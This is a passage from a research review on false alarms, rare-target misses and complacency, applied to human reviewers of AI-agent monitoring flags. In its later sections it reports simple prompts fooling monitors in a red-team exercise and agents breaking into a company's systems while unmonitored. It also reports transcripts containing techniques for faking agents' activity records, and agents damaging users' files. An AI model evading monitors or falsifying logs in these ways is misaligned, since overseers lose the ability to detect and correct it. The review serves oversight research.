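The effect of false alarms on compliance is better established than their effect on reliance. Researchers call the loss of compliance caused by false alarms the "cry wolf" effect. People respond more slowly and, in extreme cases, habitually ignore the alarm. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) reports that air traffic controllers generally thought a program for predicting conflicts between aircraft gave an unacceptable number of false or nuisance alerts.

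When faults are rare, false alarms will shape people's experience of an aid even if misses are equally harmful. The monitor in the example produces about 100 false alarms for every bad run it misses. A reviewer will see false alarms every day and may never hear about the miss.

Responding to alarms more slowly or less often can be reasonable. When only 8% of alarms are real, a reviewer has to check about 12 on average to find a real one, so checking is worthwhile only if the harm it could prevent outweighs the effort of those 12 checks. It may therefore be sensible to ignore a nuisance alert about a trivial fault, but not an equally unreliable alert about a collision.

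### Why people miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of faulty items when those items are rare, even without an aid. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of the displays, 16% when they appeared in 10%, and 30% when they appeared in 1%. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later experiments that found the same effect with driving hazards, baggage X-rays and mammograms.

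Training does not stop people from missing rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

People miss rare targets mainly because they need more evidence before reporting one, which is known as having a higher criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) analysed 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which targets were rare (1% to 30% of trials) with one in which they appeared in about half of the trials. When targets were rare, people's criterion was higher by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not change significantly (a difference of 0.13, p = .265). Professionals and novices did not differ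 reliably.

The true shift may be smaller. Less precise studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include. Most of the experiments also used base rates between 2% and 5%, far above the 0.1% in the monitoring example.

A higher criterion is partly a reasonable response to rarity. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best criterion is

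c = ln[(1 − b) / b] / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. A person with a d′ of 2 should therefore have a criterion of 0 when half of the items are faulty and 2.3 when 1% are. At 2.3 she would miss about 90% of the faulty items, and still make the fewest errors possible. This is a bad policy for tumours or weapons because a miss there does far more harm than a false alarm. For 0 to be the best criterion at a base rate of 1%, a miss would have to be 99 times as bad.

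People may also stop looking too soon, and a lower criterion for reporting a target can't help if they never looked at it. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes an experiment in which people searching for rare targets made fewer eye movements and more often failed to look at the target at all.

Feedback makes people shift further towards reporting nothing when targets are rare. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, the shift was 0.97 standard deviations larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that they were right to report nothing, which may lead them to expect nothing. Without feedback, the shift disappeared in some recent experiments. In tasks where people sort items into categories, it can even reverse, with people starting to count borderline cases once clear examples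 become rare.

Attempts to reduce the effect have had limited success. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven methods, and only one increased detection. That method, which inserted short bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback, also increased false alarms.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered probes, which are trials with known targets, through a search and gave feedback after each one. People then missed fewer rare targets, without changing their criterion for reporting one. But the benefit depended on how often the probes contained the same kind of target. Eye tracking showed that probes drew people's attention towards the features of the targets they had practised on, so they may do little to help people find kinds of fault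 that the probes don't include. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding such test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

### Complacency when the aid is silent

Faults are even rarer among the items that a reliable aid leaves unflagged. In the monitoring example, only one of the 9,891 unflagged runs is bad. A reviewer who checked 100 unflagged runs a day would find a bad one about once every 99 days. On the other days the reviewer would find nothing, which would make checking seem pointless.

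Researchers call the resulting drop in vigilance complacency. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguish it from automation bias by the kind of error the aid makes. People show automation bias when they follow wrong advice, and complacency when they fail to notice that advice is missing. Both can appear the first time an aid fails after a long run of success.

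An unreliable aid can sometimes protect people from complacency. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites a simulator study in which drivers whose system was prone to false alarms did better than drivers with perfect alarms when the system missed a critical event, because they had already learned to ignore its alarms.

Kunar ran two experiments on an imperfect aid for finding rare targets. In each, 20 people without medical training looked for tumours in 1,000 mammograms under each of two conditions. Of the 1,000 images, 100 contained a tumour. The aid drew a red box on 80 of these, but put 20 of the boxes in the wrong place. It also drew a box on 225 of the 900 healthy images.

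In both experiments, people missed the fewest tumours when the box was in the right place and the most when there was no box. They also made more false alarms on healthy images when there was a box than when there wasn't. Neither experiment had a condition without the aid, so they can't show whether people missed more tumours because the aid showed no box. Kunar and colleagues included such a condition in earlier experiments, and found that misses increased greatly when a tumour had no box or the box was elsewhere.

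Kunar also varied when people saw the boxes:

| | Tumours missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: boxes shown from the start | 26% | 30% |
| Experiment 1: boxes available on request after a first answer | 32% | 17% |
| Experiment 2: boxes shown from the start | 29% | no significant difference |
| Experiment 2: boxes always shown after a first answer | 21% | no significant difference |

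When people could choose, they asked for the aid on only 34% of the images. When they always saw it after giving their own answer, they missed fewer tumours overall, and Kunar recommends this order for clinics. But when the box was in the right place, people missed 11% of the tumours with this order, compared with 6% when they saw the box from the start. An aid that rarely marked the wrong place might therefore work better if people saw it from the start.

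There is also reason to doubt the advantage of answering first. It came mainly from images where the box was in the wrong place, and participants said only whether a tumour was present, not where it was. Someone who mistook the healthy tissue in the box for a tumour would therefore have been counted as finding the real one. If such mistakes fully explained the advantage, false alarms on healthy images should also have risen, but they did not. Kunar calls the pattern puzzling and suggests that future studies ask participants to mark the tumour's location.

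### The best use of an imperfect aid

An ideal reader would use a lower cut-off for images with a box than for images without one, and the gap between the cut-offs would depend on how informative the boxes are. In Kunar's experiments, a box appeared on 80% of the images with a tumour and 25% of those without. A box therefore multiplies the odds of a tumour by 3.2, and the absence of a box multiplies them by 0.27. The first figure is 12 times the second, so the best cut-offs are ln(12)/d′ standard deviations apart. People with weaker judgement should give the aid more weight, because the gap is 2.5 standard deviations for a reader with a d′ of 1 and 1.2 for a reader with a d′ of 2.

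Suppose that a reader has a d′ of 2, that a criterion of 0 suits the harms involved, and that her mistakes are unrelated to the aid's. Her best possible results would be:

| | Without the aid | With the best use of the aid |
|---|---|---|
| All tumours caught | 84% | 88% |
| Healthy images wrongly reported | 16% | 12% |
| Tumours without a box caught | 84% | 63% |

Even an ideal reader would miss more of the tumours that the aid missed than they would without the aid. These extra misses alone therefore do not prove complacency, or over-reliance in any sense that implies a mistake. A researcher would have to show that readers become less vigilant than the aid's record justifies.

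People sometimes reject an aid's correct advice, both when it raises an alarm and when it stays silent. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, students who had a perfect aid knew it was perfect, yet they disagreed with 4% of its alarms and 7% of its silences. Following it would have given them a perfect score and more time for the joystick task. Participants in Seo and colleagues' study made even less use of labels that were always right, though nobody had told them the labels were perfect.

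The students would have done better to ignore the false-alarm-prone aid. Their d′ was 2.04 with it, while students without an aid reached 3.03 (p < .01). Yet the aid provided useful information, because the gauge was always safe when the aid was silent. The students' tracking was also poor, so they could not have been trading accuracy for better joystick control. Judging each alarm while doing another task seems to have hurt their performance more than the information helped.

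### Does an aid need a minimum reliability?

If people can perform worse with a poor aid than with none, there may be a level of reliability below which designers should not offer one. Wickens and Dixon looked for this level in 2007 in an informal analysis of earlier experiments. Rein and colleagues did a more formal analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using 12 studies that compared people with and without an imperfect aid. They estimated that an aid begins to help when it is right 65% of the time, which they describe as similar to Wickens and Dixon's figure. It is also close to the 64% implied by Lu and colleagues' experiment on health headlines.

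The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%. One figure is also unlikely to fit every task. Someone who is right 55% of the time can gain from an aid that would only distract an expert. *Understanding Is Key* describes experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant in which people turned to unreliable automation when faults made the plant too hard to run by hand. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, an aid helped when people had to sort shapes that were hard to tell apart.

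The share of correct responses is also a poor measure of an aid when faults are rare. When Rein and colleagues calculated the reliability of the program that predicts conflicts between aircraft, the result was above their confidence interval if they counted every pair of aircraft the program had rightly left unflagged, and below it if they counted none of those pairs.

The monitor in the example judges 99% of the 10,000 runs correctly, while a monitor that never flagged anything would judge 99.9% correctly. If the sound runs it correctly passed are excluded, the first monitor is right in 9 of 110 cases, or 8%. A 65% rule would therefore approve this monitor if those runs are counted and reject it if they are not.

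The share of flags that are correct avoids this problem, but Rein and colleagues found no statistically reliable relationship between that share and how much an aid helped. They recommend studying the question in the setting where people will use the aid.

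## Whether the findings hold for reviewers of AI monitoring systems

Two automated systems shape what a person sees when she reviews a flag about an AI agent. The agent works on a task, such as fixing a bug, and leaves a log of its commands, the files it changed and often its written reasoning. The monitor then scores how suspicious the log looks. If the score passes a threshold, the monitor flags the run and may add a summary or its reasons. The reviewer reads the flag and anything the monitor added, opens as much of the log as she has time for, and confirms or dismisses the flag.

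Monitors often read the log only after the agent has acted, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), so a confirmed flag may come too late to prevent harm. Approval prompts make the agent stop and wait for a person's permission, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) classes them as the only kind of safeguard that does this. A prompt often appears just because a rule requires permission for that type of action, so unlike a flag, it gives the person no reason to suspect a fault.

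Judging flags also differs from auditing the monitor. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which people correct single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which they watch many cases to recalibrate or redesign the system. Reviewers who see only flagged runs can learn how many flags are false, but they would have to examine unflagged runs to learn what the monitor misses.

### One set of flags, judged in different ways

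The monitor in the previous section checked 10,000 runs, of which 10 were bad, and flagged 9 bad runs and 100 good ones. Suppose a reviewer with only the log confirms 80% of the real flags and 20% of the false ones. She then catches 7.2 of the 10 bad runs and wrongly confirms 20 good ones.

The table shows how three additions to the log might change her decisions. All of the confirmation rates are invented.

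| Shown to the reviewer | Real flags confirmed | False flags confirmed | Bad runs caught (of 10) | Good runs confirmed as bad | Confirmations that are right | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | 80% | 20% | 7.2 | 20 | 26% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Log and the monitor's explanation | 95% | 45% | 8.6 | 45 | 16% | 1.77 | −0.76 |
| Log and the agent's own plausible account | 60% | 8% | 5.4 | 8 | 40% | 1.66 | 0.58 |
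| Log and evidence that sharpens her judgement | 90% | 10% | 8.1 | 10 | 45% | 2.56 | 0 |

Her ability to tell real flags from false ones is almost the same in the first three rows (d′ of about 1.7). The monitor's explanation makes her more willing to confirm flags, and the agent's account makes her more willing to dismiss them.

Whether either change is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of error is. With the monitor's explanation, reviewers make 25 more false confirmations and catch 1.35 more bad runs, so the explanation is worth having only if missing a bad run is at least 19 times as harmful as wrongly confirming a good one. With the agent's account, they make 12 fewer false confirmations but miss 1.8 more bad runs, so the account helps only if a miss is less than about 7 times as harmful as a false confirmation.

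When reviewers see the agent's account, the share of their confirmations that are right rises from 26% to 40%, but they also wrongly dismiss more flags. A team that looked only at its confirmed flags could easily miss these errors, because dismissed flags may never be checked again.

The calculation may also overestimate the reviewer's accuracy. She might have a d′ of 1.7 on an ordinary mix of runs, but the monitor flagged the 100 good runs in her queue because they resembled bad ones, and they may look bad to her too. In DeepMind's fact-checking experiments, people working alone also seem to have found the sentences on which the AI had low confidence harder than the rest.

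### Finding what the monitor missed

The reviewer can catch at most 9 of the 10 bad runs, however well she judges the flags, because the tenth is among the 9,891 runs that the monitor didn't flag.

If an auditor checks 300 of those runs at random, she has a 3% chance of finding it. If she finds nothing, she can be 95% confident only that the unflagged runs contain fewer than about 100 bad ones, ten times the number actually in the whole batch. Checking 3,000 runs and finding nothing would lower that limit to about eight. Both limits assume that she recognises every bad run she reads. Random checks can therefore reveal that a monitor misses many bad runs, but confirming that it misses almost none requires reading a very large number of runs.

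Auditors can also test a monitor by staging misbehaviour themselves. In March 2026, a staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, spent three weeks attacking part of the monitoring that Anthropic uses on its own agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, the monitoring missed the work that agents passed to other agents. Changing a single setting also made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so a monitor was much less likely to read it. Simple prompts reliably fooled the monitors, even when a monitor had a warning about the attack.

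A reviewer working through a queue of flags would not have discovered any of this. Staged tests are also limited, because they only measure how well a monitor detects the kinds of misbehaviour the testers thought of.

### What developers disclose about human review

Developers have published some figures about their monitors but very little about the people who review the flags. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic puts its monitors' catch rates above 80%, and that OpenAI says its monitors do better than employee reports. Both claims come from the companies themselves and describe the automated stage.

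OpenAI also reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic. But its monitors did not run on the cybersecurity tests in July 2026 during which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Monitoring can therefore cover nearly all traffic and still miss the most important activity.

Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated the stages of its monitoring in which an AI summarises suspicious runs and people review them. It also sometimes changes the filters that decide which runs reach reviewers without measuring how many bad runs the new filters miss. Charnock and colleagues say that when models are monitored during training, people review only some of what the automated systems flag, but they give no percentage. The human stage of the calculation above depends on the shares of real and false flags that reviewers confirm, and both are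 unknown.

The way a team chooses which flags to review greatly affects how many bad runs it catches. If the reviewer had time for only half of the 109 flags and picked them at random, she would catch 3.6 bad runs, instead of the 7.2 she would catch by reviewing them all. Under the previous section's bell-curve assumptions, the 17 flags with the highest suspicion scores would contain about 7 of the 10 bad runs. If she reviewed only those flags and confirmed 80% of the bad runs among them, she would catch 5.6 bad runs while reviewing less than a sixth of the flags.

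Some logs are too large for people to read. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. Charnock and colleagues report that the on-site work took six days instead of the planned two, and that the investigators had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The AI-assisted analysis cost roughly $400,000. Reviewers in that position are judging an AI's interpretation of the record while seeing only a small part of the record itself.

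### Approving an agent's next action

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether people make better decisions about an agent when they see more evidence. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The request looks harmless unless the person knows how the agent made the file.

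The 80 participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a full chronological log. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect in plain words, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

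In the table, a hit is a refused unsafe request and a false alarm is a refused safe request. The d′ and c values are calculated from the approval counts that Hossain and colleagues report.

| Display | Unsafe requests refused (hits) | Safe requests refused (false alarms) | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23.4 s |
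| Details, instructions and log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised by consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33.2 s |

People with more evidence refused more unsafe requests, but they also refused slightly more safe ones. From the first display to the last, d′, which measures how well people told unsafe requests from safe ones, rose by 0.52. Over the same range c, which is lower when people are more inclined to refuse, fell by 0.57. If we treat every decision as independent, which overstates the precision, the fall in c is about four standard errors and the rise in d′ a little under two. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that people became more cautious, and weaker evidence that they became better at distinguishing unsafe requests from safe ones.

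Comparing the last two displays isolates the effect of organising the evidence, but the result is inconclusive. After adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests with the organised display, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. They also decided about five seconds faster. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of the 30 unsafe requests with each display.

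This fits the earlier finding that evidence helps people most when they can check it and it comes without a verdict. The organised display showed what the action would do and left the person to decide whether the user had forbidden it. In the experiment, however, its statements were always correct. When Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor separately on 120 violations, it missed seven and reached no verdict on another six. They call for a further study in which some summaries are wrong or incomplete, since a confident but mistaken summary could mislead people more than a plain log.

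### Checking an agent's finished work

People who check finished work have to find errors in a long record, often without knowing whether it contains any. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, using Magentic-UI, a program in which an AI agent browses the web while a person supervises. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

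In the first study, people supervised the agent while it worked out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common error was that the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. This happened in six attempts, and only three of the participants noticed.

The second study compared three ways of summarising what an agent had done. People caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different questions, so the checklist may have had easier ones. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the process looked reasonable or that they would have done the same.

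For the third study, the researchers added a checklist to the full log that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the record. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. Each person saw four answers with the existing log and four with the new display. The counts below were calculated from the percentages and average ratings in the paper.

| | Existing log | New display |
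|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new display did not help people catch any more errors. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% only because people rejected two fewer correct answers. When people caught an error, they took about 41 seconds less on average with the new display, but there were so few cases that this could be chance.

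People's confidence also became a worse guide to whether they were right to accept an answer. With the existing log, they were less confident when they wrongly accepted an answer than when they rightly accepted one, so a manager could have used their confidence to decide which answers to check again. With the new display, this difference disappeared. The finding needs replication, because there were only 11 wrongly accepted answers in each condition and the confidence interval for the rise in confidence reaches almost to zero. One likely cause is that the display put a green tick beside a requirement whenever the agent's log listed it as met, even if it was not.

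*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people supervising a coding agent, found a similar gap between confidence and performance. Participants were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they detected varied widely. They ran tests and inspected the output but never produced the evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. Some produced useful evidence but misread it.

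In the approval experiment, by contrast, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the organised display than with the log. But the measure Hossain and colleagues used also improves when people make fewer mistakes, so it doesn't show that people had become better at recognising their own mistakes.

Preference was also a poor guide. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, participants liked the full log least of the four displays on average, but those who ranked the displays by how well they supported checking put it first. The earlier finding that trust and performance can differ therefore has fairly direct support among people who check agents. To find out whether its reviewers catch errors, a team has to test them on runs that it already knows are correct or incorrect.

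Time is also a constraint. Participants in the third study took almost four minutes per answer, with a reminder at five minutes, and still missed nearly half of the errors. At that pace, reviewing 109 flags would take about seven hours. Decisions in the approval experiment took around half a minute, but each concerned one action in a workflow of at most 12 steps.

### Rare faults and repeated prompts

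Half of the requests in the approval experiment were faulty, as were half of the answers in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study. The results would look different if only one request in a hundred were unsafe and people stopped unsafe requests and refused safe ones at the same rates as in the approval experiment. Out of 10,000 requests, people with the organised display would stop about 31 more unsafe ones than people with the short description. They would also refuse about 578 more safe ones, or about 19 for every extra unsafe request they stopped.

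People's rates would probably change, because people who keep approving harmless requests have little reason to read the next one closely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and attributed 105 of them partly to failures of user review. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, since approving each action could mean answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of the same cases, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. These reports show how approval fails outside a laboratory, but not how often people approve harmful actions, because they only cover cases where something went wrong.

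To reduce the number of prompts, some products ask users to approve a whole plan at once, and others let them write rules about which actions the agent may take, must ask about or must never take. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared such rules with two other designs. People who wrote rules saw fewer prompts about unwanted actions but approved more of those actions. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when the agent asked, and the other 15 ran automatically.

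Fewer prompts did not make these people more careful, but this may be due to who saw the prompts rather than to carelessness. People saw a prompt only if they had chosen "ask" for that type of action. Anyone who objected strongly could have chosen "never" instead, so those who saw the prompt were probably already more willing to say yes.

How a system records approval also matters. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people did eight online tasks themselves and watched an agent do eight others, on websites designed to manipulate users. Letting the playback continue counted as approval, so a participant who stopped paying attention approved everything. Hossain and colleagues summarise the study as finding that overseeing the agent helped people avoid the manipulative designs but also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

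Rarity may affect people who review flags less than the low overall rate of misbehaviour suggests. How readily a reviewer reports a fault should depend on the share of bad runs in her own queue, which the monitor has already raised from 0.1% to about 8%. An auditor of unflagged runs faces a share of about 0.01%, far below any in the experiments on rare targets. Reviewers at work may seldom learn whether they were right. That could protect them somewhat, since feedback strengthened the effect of rarity in those experiments, but it also leaves them no way to discover their own mistakes.

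### Where the evidence is indirect

The persuasion that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed favoured the agent, as in the third row of the first table. The second row, in which the monitor's explanation makes a reviewer confirm too many flags, is an inference, because none of the agent experiments above gave people a monitor's verdict with reasons. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's work with CriticGPT, whose critiques may have persuaded some reviewers that sound answers were faulty, but nobody checked this.

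Explanations tend to make people accept a system's conclusions, while a long run of false alarms makes them slower to act on its warnings, so the two effects may also cancel out. A reviewer who sees eleven false alarms in every twelve flags may learn to discount even a well-argued flag. Researchers could test which effect is stronger by giving experienced reviewers a queue with a realistic share of correct flags and varying at random whether each flag comes with reasons, links to the log, or neither. They would need many flags, because only about one in twelve would be correct.

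Expertise should help, but it is hard to say how much. In earlier experiments, journalists were less likely than crowdworkers to accept an AI's wrong scores, but radiologists became less likely to overrule an AI's mistakes when they saw heatmaps. The technology workers who checked Magentic-UI's answers had some experience with agents and still missed 11 of the 24 errors in each condition. A reviewer who knows the code and systems an agent has worked on has an advantage that none of these people had. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly studied oversight through artificial checking tasks and have only begun to look at how people oversee agents in their own work.

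A monitor's stated reasons may also differ from what actually raised its score. This matters less for judging a single flag than for auditing the monitor. If the monitor reports that the agent deleted a file, a reviewer can check the log for the deletion and doesn't need to know whether it triggered the flag. But an auditor wants to know what the monitor will miss in future, and an inaccurate account of its reasoning would mislead her.

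Checking a claim against the log works only if the log is complete and accurate. Charnock and colleagues report that in the Hugging Face case, an estimated 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood reviewed contained techniques for faking the record of what an agent had done. Hossain and colleagues use a separate recorder to capture each action instead of relying on the agent's own account, but they still assume that this record is complete.

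The findings about source labels are the least likely to carry over. In those experiments, people saw a warning from "fact-checkers" or "an AI tool" a few times and knew little about the source except its name. A reviewer knows that her flags come from an AI, and after a few weeks she has seen how often they are false. That experience should affect her trust in the flags far more than the label does. She has much less experience of the monitor's misses, so how much she trusts it when it raises no flag may still depend mostly on what other people tell her about it.
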